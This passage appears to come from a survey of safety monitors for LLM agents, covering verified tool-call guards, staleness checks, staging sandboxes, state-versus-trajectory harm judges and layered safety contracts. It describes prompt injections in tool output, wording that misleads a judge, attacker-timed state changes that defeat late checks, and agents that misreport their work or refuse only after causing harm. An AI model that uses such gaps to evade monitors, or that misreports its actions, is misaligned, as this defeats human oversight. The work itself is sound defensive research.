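The last condition deals with missing data. Suppose a rule forbids cancelling delivered orders, and an order's record has no delivery status. A program that blocks the call only when it can show the order was delivered would let it through. LEANGUARD treats the missing status as an error and denies the call.

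In one example, an instruction planted in a tool's output tells a shopping agent to exchange an item and charge the price difference to the attacker's gift card. LEANGUARD blocks the call because the customer has not confirmed the exchange and the card does not belong to the account. The agent then asks the customer, and LEANGUARD allows the corrected call.

The paper's main theorem is that, for every policy and every context, if LEANGUARD returns "allow", the context satisfies the policy's logical meaning. Lean checks the proof when someone builds the policy, so LEANGUARD need not construct a proof for each call. The theorem covers the decision and the facts it used, but not what the tool does next. A cancellation tool that also deleted the customer's account would pass every check on the order. Sankar and colleagues therefore reviewed 199 tools for the DTap benchmark and wrote contracts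 that list the effects of each call. The session needs permission for every listed effect.

LEANGUARD also handles the lost success report that could lead APPA to send an announcement twice. It records a "dispatch reservation" before the tool runs. If the result never arrives, the reservation stays in place and the agent cannot repeat a call that may run only once. However, a call that did fail also stays blocked until someone finds out what happened.

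LEANGUARD blocked every forbidden call on τ²-bench. Task success fell from 72.7% without LEANGUARD to 68.9% when the agent learned only that its call had not run. When LEANGUARD also returned the violated rule and a hint, success was 70.9%, which is not significantly different from the unguarded 72.7%.

LEANGUARD reduced success on harmless tasks far more in the read-only sessions on DTap, mostly because of the chosen permissions. The agents solved 1,918 harmless cases without the guard but not with it. In 992 of these, LEANGUARD first intervened by blocking a patient registration in the medical system, and in another 810 by blocking an unauthorized write. Excluding the medical tasks, the guard lowered the success rate of direct attacks from 59.9% to 2.5% and success on harmless tasks from 60.2% to 24.3%.

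More generous permissions would not help with calls whose effects LEANGUARD cannot model, such as shell commands and market orders without a stated price. The monitor could not check such an order against a spending limit because it could not determine the order's cost.

### When the state changes after the check

A check on the current state can go out of date before the call takes effect, as when the directory lookup misses a member added just before delivery. Blocking the call if anything has changed would guard against this, but it would also block calls over the many changes that do not matter.

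*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares three checks made at the moment an agent writes data. A *global-epoch guard* blocks the write if anything in the system has changed since the agent looked. A *version guard* blocks it if the record has a new version number. A *predicate guard* ignores version numbers and rechecks whether the conditions for the action hold. In the paper's example, an agent wants to mark a saved copy of a dataset as the official one. It has seen version 17, which has passed validation.

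| Change before the write | Global-epoch guard | Version guard | Predicate guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails, version becomes 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit counter changes, version becomes 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A monitoring note appears elsewhere, version stays 17 | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

Only the first change makes the action unsafe. Zheng, Long and colleagues tested the guards on 16 kinds of operation in a PostgreSQL database, with a second program changing the data at the worst possible moment. No guard allowed an unsafe write under the conditions the rules covered. The global-epoch guard blocked the write after all 1,600 harmless changes, the version guard after 80% of them, and the predicate guard after none.

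The predicate guard's advantage depends on a complete list of conditions. The experiment included five hazards that the list omitted, such as an approval that expires after the agent reads it, and the predicate guard missed all five. The other two guards caught the three that changed the record itself, because they react even to changes nobody anticipated. All three guards missed the other two hazards, a new reference to a file the agent was about to delete and a used-up quota, because both were stored in other tables.

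Adding the missing condition was not enough to fix the deletion. In 100 trials, another program was still adding a reference when the deletion started. The database evaluated the new condition on the state from before that reference became visible, so the deletion went through every time. The deletion stopped going through only when both programs had to lock the file's record before doing anything. For the slide deck, the mail server would similarly have to keep the group's membership unchanged from the check until delivery. The agent's monitor cannot ensure this unless the mail server supports it.

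A separate check before the write did not help when the other program always acted between the check and the write. Unsafe writes occurred in 45.5% of cases, the same as with no check. With more natural timing, the gap was so short that the same check allowed unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts in any setting, compared with 66.0% without a check in one busy setting. A late check therefore prevents most accidental conflicts, but it is weak against an attacker who can choose when to act.

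The version number also has to come from a trustworthy source. When the guard used the number that the model wrote in its proposal, it allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of cases. Models sometimes wrote a wrong number, which could match the record's new version by chance. When the software instead remembered the number from its own earlier read, the guard allowed no unsafe writes in the same test.

### Calls that succeed in the wrong place

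A tool call may do something the agent did not intend without returning an error. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) calls this a *silent failure*. For example, an agent reads a file and decides to replace lines 40 to 52. If someone inserts a line at the top before the edit runs, the agent overwrites the wrong lines and the editing tool reports success.

To measure such failures, Althoubi prepared 640 edits to 224 Python files and specified the correct result of each in advance. After the text shifted by one line, edits that used line numbers silently corrupted 99.1% of files. Edits that named a function modified the wrong one in 12.7% of cases even when the file had not changed, because some files contained several functions with the same name.

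Edits that had to quote the old text exactly never failed silently, but they worked on only 17.6% of the altered files, because the tool refused an edit when the quoted text no longer matched. Approximate matching raised the success rate to 97.7%, but 2.3% of edits failed silently. The silent failure rate rose to 39.3% when an edit had several parts, because each part had less text to match. Althoubi's method looks for a match but refuses the edit if the match is ambiguous. It failed silently once in 8,320 trials.

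An edit that quotes the old text includes a condition on the current state, much like the predicate guard's. Other calls could do the same. For example, a call to email the launch group could list the members the agent expects, and the mail server could refuse to deliver if the real list differs. But this check would only test whether the list matches the agent's expectation. If the agent had read the list and wrongly thought the consultant was an employee, the deck would still go out.

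### Learning to predict later failures

Checks on the next state can miss harm that has become unavoidable but has not yet happened. Pandya and colleagues, whose shopping assistant has to protect its user's bank balance, train a guardrail to look further ahead. Let the margin ℓ(*s*) measure how far state *s* is from failure, with negative values meaning that failure has occurred. The *safety value* of a situation *z* is

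*V*(*z*) = max over policies π of (min over times *t* of ℓ(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>)).

*V* is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it does everything it can to avoid failure from now on. If *V* is negative, no sequence of actions can prevent failure. The guardrail estimates *V* for each proposed action and replaces the action with a safer one if the estimate is too low.

Suppose a shopping cart must cost no more than $50 at checkout and the agent can remove only two more items. The cart contains items for $25, $25, $20, $10 and $10, a total of $90. Removing the two most expensive items brings the total to $40. If the agent removes a $10 item first, the total falls to $80, which looks like progress, but the agent can no longer meet the limit because removing a $25 item next only brings the total to $55.

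Pandya and colleagues tested a similar task with a $50 budget and eight different carts. Their guardrail, a fine-tuned model with one billion parameters, stayed within budget for seven of the eight, compared with five for the same model without this fine-tuning. GPT-4o also stayed within budget for seven, without training for the task.

A larger experiment used a simulated car that the models steered from text descriptions of the road. The guardrail reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version with direct access to the simulator's state succeeded in 85.2%. GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting succeeded in 39.5%, though newer models might do better. The guardrail was also overconfident, as it detected the danger in only 56% of cases where its own recovery would not have prevented a failure.

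The experiment also included a monitor that stopped the run when it detected danger. It had the lowest failure rate because the simulation ended before the car could crash. A real car would keep moving, so the guardrail needs a safe action to substitute for the dangerous one. The same applies to an agent halfway through moving a customer's data.

The method offers no guarantee because both the estimate and the recovery actions are learned. Training requires a simulator that shows when failures occur, and the trained guardrail covers only one fixed rule. Both conditions are easier to meet for a shopping cart than for a company's whole computer system.

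### Running the action on a copy

If an action's effect is difficult to predict, the system can try the action somewhere harmless first. Many recent systems give the agent a *copy-on-write* workspace, where it reads the real files but writes its changes to a private copy. The user or a program can then inspect the changes and commit or discard them. This suits preservation rules well, because a program can list every changed file and compare the list with what the task allows.

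Sandlock offers this for files, and Wang and Zheng also let the user keep the captured changes for later. *Aegis OS* (2026) describes a system in which a coding agent can edit its own copy and run commands without asking, but needs approval to commit the result. Users then get fewer approval requests, and each one comes with a set of changes they can examine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) builds staging into the file system, so several agents can work on separate views of the same files.

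A system that takes snapshots must also compare the snapshot with the state after the command. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a simpler system that takes a snapshot before a risky command and restores it only if the command reports an error. A command that deletes the wrong folder usually reports success, so this system would discard the snapshot and keep the damage.

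Copying files also cannot undo effects outside the sandbox. *DeltaBox* (2026) can quickly return an agent's sandbox to an earlier point, but it does not undo writes to a remote database. Undoing those writes requires support from the remote service, a delay before the write, or a second action that compensates for the first.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, use the delay. Their system treats a whole task as a transaction. While the agent works, changes to files go into a private copy, and outgoing messages and requests wait in an outbox. The system also records which results came from which data. At the end, it checks everything together and either commits the changes and releases the outbox, or discards both. In symbols,

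commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*),

where *T* is the transaction, *E* is its outside effects, and *W* and *D* are its local writes and deletions.

In one example, an agent investigates a service failure by reading logs that contain a secret key. It summarizes the logs and prepares a message to the team on duty. Each step is normal, but the message may contain something derived from the key. Because the message is still in the outbox when the check runs, the system can stop it.

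In tests on 45 risky workflows, agents without protection completed a violation every time. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14 of the 45, and Cordon stopped them all. The success rate on ordinary tasks changed no more than it would between repeated measurements. The evidence is limited because the team testing Cordon also chose the workflows and adapted the existing defences.

These tests leave some problems with staging unresolved. An agent that needs a reply to its message cannot get one while the message is in the outbox. The real files may also change while the agent works on its copy, which brings back the problem of stale checks. If the model has read a secret, discarding the copy does not undo that.

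Another limit of trial runs is that they can reveal an effect only if the copy includes the part of the world that produces it. In the slide deck example, the staged email is addressed to the launch group, just like the original call, so inspecting the outbox would not reveal that the consultant is a recipient. The mail server would have to expand the group into its members before the check.

### What a state rule leaves out

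Someone has to choose in advance which state matters. OSGuard can test whether an agent preserves two history entries because its designers put them there. A company would have to list everything of value that an agent might damage, and the five hazards that the predicate guard missed suggest that such a list can easily be incomplete.

Researchers in reinforcement learning worked on this problem before language-model agents became common. Their usual example was a robot that knocks over a vase because its objective does not mention vases. Some proposed penalizing the robot for making any situation harder to reach than if it had done nothing, so that designers would not have to list everything worth protecting. The robot would be penalized for breaking the vase because nobody can get the whole vase back. But the robot needs a model of what it could otherwise have reached, and a simple version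 of the penalty also discourages intended changes, such as permanently deleting the YouTube history.

The monitor also cannot observe much of the world. The company can inspect its own mail server but not the consultant's private mailbox, so it cannot directly check whether "no outside mailbox ever holds a copy" is true. It can check its delivery log, which records what left the company but not whether an employee later photographed the slides. V3AST-Bench avoids this problem because its designers control both the receiving server and the agent's computer.

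A state may also lack any record of how it came about. Final bank balances do not show whether the agent split a payment, and mailboxes do not show whether it asked for permission before sending an email. A monitor that reads only the mailboxes therefore cannot enforce a rule that the agent must ask first.

Other harms consist entirely of text. With LEANGUARD's explanations of denied calls switched on, 289 attacks on DTap still succeeded, none of them through a call that changed state. LEANGUARD had allowed no calls in 158 of these attacks and only reads in the other 131. The harm was in the replies, which, for example, misstated a bill or asked for passport details under a false pretext. For customer service and travel attacks that the benchmark judged by the reply alone, the success rate fell only from 41.0% to 30.2%.

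An evaluator can still use world state as evidence about what an agent writes. Some tasks in V3AST-Bench test whether an agent misreports what it did, and the evaluator can compare the agent's structured report with independently computed facts. This can expose a false claim that every test passed, but not a misleading reply whose factual claims are all true.

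## Using several levels together

Checking a run at more than one level helps only if the checks miss different harms. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* tests this most directly. Its experiment used the same language model judge and definition of harm throughout, and varied what the judge could see after an agent's run had ended.

### The same judge with different evidence

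The trajectory judge read the task, every tool call and the agent's final message. The state judge saw none of the agent's calls or messages. It had to use read-only tools to find any damage in the environment the agent had worked in. The paper illustrates the difference with a case much like the slide deck, where only looking up the group's members reveals an outside address.

Two of the three test environments came from DTap, the benchmark on which Sankar and colleagues tested LEANGUARD. The agent worked with files and a shell in one and with a web browser in the other. The third was OS-Harm, a benchmark of desktop work that covers deliberate misuse, prompt injection and the agent's own mistakes. Both judges gave a verdict on 127 runs with confirmed harm.

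| Environment | Harms | Both judges caught it | State judge only | Trajectory judge only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files and shell | 44 | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Browser | 22 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 127 | 66 | 33 | 10 | 18 |

The trajectory judge caught 60% of the harms and the state judge 78%. At least one of them caught 86%.

The state judge's lead comes entirely from DTap, where it caught 89% of the harms involving files and 95% of those in the browser, compared with 68% and 23% for the trajectory judge. On OS-Harm, the trajectory judge caught 67% and the state judge 64%, a difference of only two runs.

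The benchmarks establish harm differently, which probably explains much of this. For the DTap runs, a separate check confirmed the harm by inspecting the environment, so every harm in the count had left a trace there. People labelled the OS-Harm runs from the trajectory. Each set of labels therefore favours one of the judges, and the overall percentages depend on how many runs came from each benchmark. The state judge also had less evidence on OS-Harm, where it could read recorded screens and the original files but could not query a live computer.

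In most of the harms that only the state judge caught, the agent put data in an unexpected place or replaced one entry with another. These actions looked like ordinary writes in the trajectory. Of the ten harms that only the trajectory judge caught, eight were OS-Harm runs in which the harm was obeying an instruction and the environment did not change.

Some harms that both judges missed show what a state check needs. In one run, the state judge checked before the harmful effect had happened. In another, the agent deleted a file, but the state judge had no snapshot from before the run, so it could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. A monitor for a preservation rule needs such a snapshot for the same reason.

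DTap's own state checks, which are fixed programs that look for a particular result, caught only 8 of the 44 harms involving files. The experiment deliberately varied how the agent caused each harm, for example by having it save data to a different folder, and many of the checks covered only one location. A rule about world state covers every route to a harm only if the program that checks it does not depend on the route taken.

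However, the two judges differed in more than the evidence they saw. The trajectory judge answered in a single step, while the state judge made an average of 24.1 tool calls per run on OS-Harm. Some of the state judge's success may be due to this extra work. The experiment also used only one agent model per environment and did not repeat the judgements to check that they were stable.

### The cost of accepting either verdict

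The simplest way to combine two judges is to report harm whenever either of them does. This catches more harm but also includes both judges' false alarms. On the 86 harmless OS-Harm runs, the trajectory judge raised 6 false alarms, the state judge raised 14, and the combination raised 15.

Adding the state judge to the trajectory judge on OS-Harm caught 6 more harms but also raised 9 more false alarms. This is worthwhile if missing a harm is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. In the browser environment, neither judge raised a false alarm, but the state judge gave no verdict on 26 of the 53 harmless runs.

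A company can also use disagreement between the judges to choose which runs a person should review. On OS-Harm the judges agreed in 123 of 147 runs, so a reviewer would have had to examine only the other 24. The shared verdicts were still wrong 15% of the time, compared with 20% when either judge's verdicts were accepted on all 147 runs.

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, build the either-verdict rule into a benchmark of 716 coding tasks. For a run *r*,

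harm(*r*) = rules(*r*) ∨ judge(*r*),

where ∨ means "or". The rules look for damage in the recorded changes to the environment and for forbidden commands and tool calls. A language model then reads the whole run to find harm that no single step shows. The model can add a violation but cannot cancel one that the rules found, so an agent cannot talk its way out of a recorded deletion. The price is that every false alarm from the rules also stands.

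SABER separately counts runs in which the agent refuses only after doing the harm, which made up 9.0% of Claude Opus 4.6's harmful runs. A check of the final message alone would record these runs as refusals, as it would the runs that *Mind the GAP* counted.

*OS-Sentinel* (2025) also combines fixed rules with a model, for agents that operate phones. The rules detect changes to the system, and the model judges screenshots and actions in context. The model is meant to catch violations that depend on context, which rules miss, and the rules are meant to catch explicit changes that a model can overlook. But the two components differ both in what they read and in how they judge it, so if the pair does better than either component alone, the comparison does not show which difference was responsible.

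*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this point. Its grading system runs fixed checks on records of the agent's calls, the logs of the services it used and the final state. In more than 2,000 runs by five models, the system found 27 safety violations. A language model that read the full transcript, including every tool call, and the source code of the checks missed 12 of them.

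Ye and colleagues then also gave the model the service logs. It missed the same 12 violations and raised 2 false alarms. The logs did not help because the model applied the rules unreliably and sometimes produced excuses for the agent's actions. A program that compares a call's arguments with a list does not have this problem.

Human reviewers who did not know which method had flagged a run agreed with the fixed checks on all 12 violations. However, the 27 violations include only those the grading system found. In 2 of 50 cases that both methods had passed, the reviewers found a safety problem or a failure to recover from an error.

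### One judge with all the evidence

A company might try to save money by giving all the evidence to one judge. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage* tested this by giving the state judge the trajectory as well as its tools. On OS-Harm, this judge made 12.6 tool calls per run, compared with 24.1 without the trajectory. Its evidence-gathering calls fell from 18.5 to 7.4, with the same model, tools and limit on its work.

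The judge with both sources caught 69% of the harms on OS-Harm, compared with 77% for the two separate judges combined. In the DTap environments, the separate judges were ahead by only one or two runs. One explanation is that a judge that has read a plausible account of the run is less likely to check it.

Fewer tool calls are not necessarily a fault, since the judge may have found some of the information it needed in the trajectory. The judge with both sources cost 58% as much per run as the state judge and caught slightly more of the OS-Harm harms, 42 of 61 compared with 39. According to the paper's abstract, it missed more harms than the state judge, but the detailed results show this only in the browser, where the difference was one run. The evidence that it checked less is therefore stronger than the evidence that it was less accurate than the state judge.

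A trajectory can also contain wording that influences the judge. In a small test, an agent ran the same harmful command with the same result under differently worded instructions. When the instructions asked it to confirm that the operation had gone as specified, the trajectory judge caught the harm in 4 of 6 runs. When they also said that everything was authorized, it caught the harm in 1 of 6. The state judge was not shown this wording and caught the harm in all 6 runs under both sets of instructions.

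The test is too small to establish the effect. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about a quarter of the time (*p* = 0.24). The whole decline also came from one of the two tasks.

The judge's explanations are consistent with this. Across the two DTap environments, it missed 31 harms, and in 16 of these cases its explanation included a phrase such as "as instructed". Such a phrase appeared in only 1 of its 35 correct reports of harm. However, a judge may mention an instruction without relying on it.

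Whether an action is harmful can depend on whether the user approved it, so a judge that ignores authorization is not always better. A state judge therefore needs a trustworthy record of what the user approved, and the agent's own report is a poor source for this.

### Three contracts

All these judges examined runs that had already ended. To prevent harm, a monitor needs the relevant facts before the agent acts, and some facts become available later than others. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues from this that no single layer of checks can make an agent safe.

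In one example, a caregiver asks a care-home robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, check whether the residents are drinking enough, bring water if needed and leave them alone during rest periods. A language model turns the request into a plan, which has to pass three layers.

Each layer has an *assume-guarantee contract*. If its assumption holds, the layer provides its guarantee with a stated probability. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

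| Layer | When it can check | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes its surroundings | An authorized person made the request | The plan matches the request and breaks no policy or ethical rule |
| Operational | Once sensors report the surroundings, before the robot moves | The user layer's guarantee holds | The robot acts only under conditions for which it is certified |
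| Functional | While the robot moves | The operational layer's guarantee holds | No collision or excessive force occurs, and any violation leads to a correction or a safe stop |

In the example, the user layer rejects a plan to enter a room during a rest period. The operational layer blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there. The functional layer stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor. The plan contains no information about the procedure or the resident.

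Bensalem and colleagues separate these layers by when information becomes available, so they differ from the levels of text, tool calls and world state. For the slide deck, the user layer would check whether the employee may share it with the launch team. The operational layer would look up who belongs to the group now. The functional layer would ensure that the mail server delivers to those people and nobody else.

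### How reliable the whole system is

Let *F*<sub>U</sub>, *F*<sub>O</sub> and *F*<sub>F</sub> be the events that the user, operational and functional guarantees fail. The run is safe if none of them happens. The probability that at least one happens cannot exceed the sum of the three probabilities, so

P(safe) ≥ 1 − [P(*F*<sub>U</sub>) + P(*F*<sub>O</sub>) + P(*F*<sub>F</sub>)].

This bound holds whether or not the failures are related. If the sum is greater than 1, the right-hand side is negative and the bound gives no information. The table compares the bound with the result for independent failures, assuming all three layers are equally reliable.

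| Probability that each guarantee holds | Lower bound for all three | Value if failures are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 − 0.03 = 0.97 | 0.970 |
| 0.9 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.729 |
| 0.6 | 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, no information | 0.216 |

If three layers each have a guarantee that holds with probability 0.9, each guarantee fails in 10 of every 100 runs. In the worst case, they fail in different runs, so 30 runs are unsafe. At 0.6, each guarantee fails in 40 of every 100 runs, and together the failures could cover all 100. With three equally reliable layers, the bound is useful only if each guarantee holds more than two thirds of the time.

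Even a bound of 0.97 may be too low for an agent that runs often, because that bound alone would allow 30 unsafe runs in every 1,000.

The three layers check different requirements, and all of them have to hold, so even a very reliable user layer does nothing to prevent a collision. Adding a layer is therefore different from adding a second judge, which checks for the same harm as the first and can catch what the first misses.

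Better information gives a more precise answer. If a team measures how often the operational guarantee holds among plans that passed the user layer correctly, and does the same for the functional layer, it can multiply the probabilities:

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O | U) × P(F | U and O),

where U, O and F mean that the corresponding guarantee holds and the vertical bar means "given". For the robot, Bensalem and colleagues use illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, which give 0.857. Their values for the three layers measured separately are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, and the simple bound is then 0.77.

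The paper also offers a tighter bound that adds the probabilities of two layers failing together, but this formula is not a valid lower bound. If all three layers fail in a run, the added terms count that run three times instead of twice. In the paper's worked example, the formula gives 0.830, which is above the exact value of 0.826 calculated from the same failure rates. The simple bound does not have this problem.

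Estimating the probabilities is harder than combining them. Each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps, so standard statistical methods for independent samples do not apply directly. A team also has to estimate the probabilities again whenever it changes the language model. Bensalem and colleagues, whose position paper includes no experiments, list this estimation as an open problem.

### Whether one late checker could be enough

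Bensalem and colleagues consider several alternatives to their design. One is to train safe behaviour into the system instead of checking it in layers. They see training as a complement to contracts and think it unlikely to replace them, though they leave the question open. Another is to require yes-or-no guarantees, which they prefer where possible but consider unrealistic for a whole system that includes a language model and imperfect sensors.

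Running three checks takes time, so the design suits agents that plan over periods longer than the checks take. The contracts also do not require the agent to be useful, so a layer could meet its guarantee by blocking every action.

A single late checker with a memory is a more serious challenge to the paper's argument. By the paper's definitions, each stage has all the information from earlier stages plus something new. A checker that runs during the robot's movement and remembers everything therefore has the request, the policy, the sensor data and the movement so far, which is enough to judge all three requirements.

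A monitor that watches a robot's movement may detect a violation too late to prevent it, for example after the robot has entered a forbidden room. A single program could avoid this by checking the plan before the robot starts and the surroundings before it moves, then watching the movement.

Bensalem and colleagues anticipate this reply and count such a program as a three-layer design with its internal boundaries hidden. This makes their claim very hard to refute, because any single program that succeeds counts as three layers. Their argument shows that some checks have to happen at different times, but not that separate components have to perform them.

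Separate components still have practical advantages. A team can test each one, estimate its failure rate and replace it without repeating all the work. If one language model performs all three checks, a single misleading input may defeat them all.

For software agents, even the need for three separate times is doubtful. The paper requires the intent check to use only information available before any observation of the world, on the grounds that actions are often irreversible. But irreversible actions only require a check before the first harmful change, and looking up the members of a mail group changes nothing. A monitor can store the employee's request, look up the group and answer both questions just before the email call.

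Existing systems already combine levels. Bensalem and colleagues describe Agent-C as checking intent without considering the environment, but Agent-C queries the shop's database before it allows a call. In the slide deck example, one check before the call could serve as both the user and operational layers. The functional layer would still be needed unless the mail server kept the group's membership fixed from the check until delivery.

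The argument for three stages is stronger for the robot, because its surroundings keep changing while it acts. Early checks are also useful for software agents that carry out long tasks. If a monitor detects only at the tenth step that the user had no right to request the task, the first nine steps may already have changed something.

### Deriving call rules from harms

A company that wants to check tool calls has to decide which rules to write. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose starting from harms in the world and working back to rules for the calls. They adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from aviation and other high-risk fields that looks for dangerous interactions between parts of a system, even when no single part has failed.

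The paper's example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. It can list events, change an event and send email. A user adds a medical appointment that overlaps with a meeting with a colleague. The agent moves the meeting and emails the colleague about the change, revealing the medical appointment. No attacker is involved, and each tool works correctly.

The analysis begins with the people the agent affects and what each of them values. For each value, the team describes a possible loss, looks for behaviour that could cause it, and writes a requirement against that behaviour. It then turns the requirement into a rule that a program can check.

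| Step | Privacy | Timely notice |
|---|---|---|
| Who values it | The user | The other people at the meeting |
| Possible loss | Private information leaks | People learn about a change too late |
| Requirement | Emails contain only essential details of the event unless the user authorizes more | The agent promptly tells everyone at the meeting about a change |
| Rule for tool calls | No email contains data that is private to someone other than its recipient | After each change, the agent sends one email to every person at the meeting |

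The privacy rule restricts the flow of data, and the notice rule restricts the order of calls. The team is looking for call rules that fall within the obligation of its world-level requirement, so that following the rules ensures the requirement is met. It relies on human judgement for this instead of a precise trace relation.

Doshi and colleagues sort the resulting rules by how the system should enforce them. The system blocks some actions automatically, requires others, allows safe ones without asking, and refers uncertain ones to the user. For instance, the agent could send the first notice of a changed meeting without asking, but would need the user's approval to include private information. They want the system to ask only when a decision might lead to a real loss, because people who receive too many requests stop reading them carefully.

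The two rules in the example can conflict. The agent moved the meeting because of the medical appointment, so the new time is derived from private data. If the privacy rule covers everything derived from private data, it blocks the email that the notice rule requires. One cautious policy in the paper forbids all email after the agent has listed the calendar's events, which would cause the same conflict. The team could instead hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, or ask the user to approve the release of the new time.

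Writing down both requirements before deployment makes such a conflict easier to find. A team that considered only privacy might choose the ban on email and later discover that people were missing their meetings.

The rules also need reliable information about the tools. Doshi and colleagues propose labelling every tool offered through MCP with what it can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. A company can check the labels on its own tools. For tools from an open market, they acknowledge that someone would have to certify the labels or restrict agents to trusted suppliers. If the PDF converter had a false label, the rules would allow its undeclared upload.

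The evidence so far is a small formal model of the calendar agent. Doshi and colleagues wrote it in Alloy, a language whose analyser searches every possible run up to a chosen size. The analyser quickly found runs that leaked private data when the model had no rules. After they added rules and approval steps, it found no leaks, and the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the people involved. This result applies only to runs of the model within the size limit, not to real tools. They leave an enforcement program for real agents and a broader evaluation to future work.

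For the slide deck, the method would start with the loss "an outsider obtains a confidential file". The team would then ask how an agent could cause it, and might list outside addresses, file uploads, scripts and mail groups with outside members. For the mail groups, it could write a rule requiring a directory lookup before the agent sends any confidential attachment. Starting from the loss encourages the team to look for more ways the file could leak, but someone still has to know that a group can contain outsiders.

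Language models can help with this search, but a tool that uses them can introduce its own hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and identifies hazards such as unlogged model calls, manipulated system descriptions that steer the analysis, and reports released with unresolved validation errors. It derives 29 principles for the tool from these hazards and links each to the specific code that enforces it. A reviewer can then trace a check in the program back to the loss it is meant to prevent.
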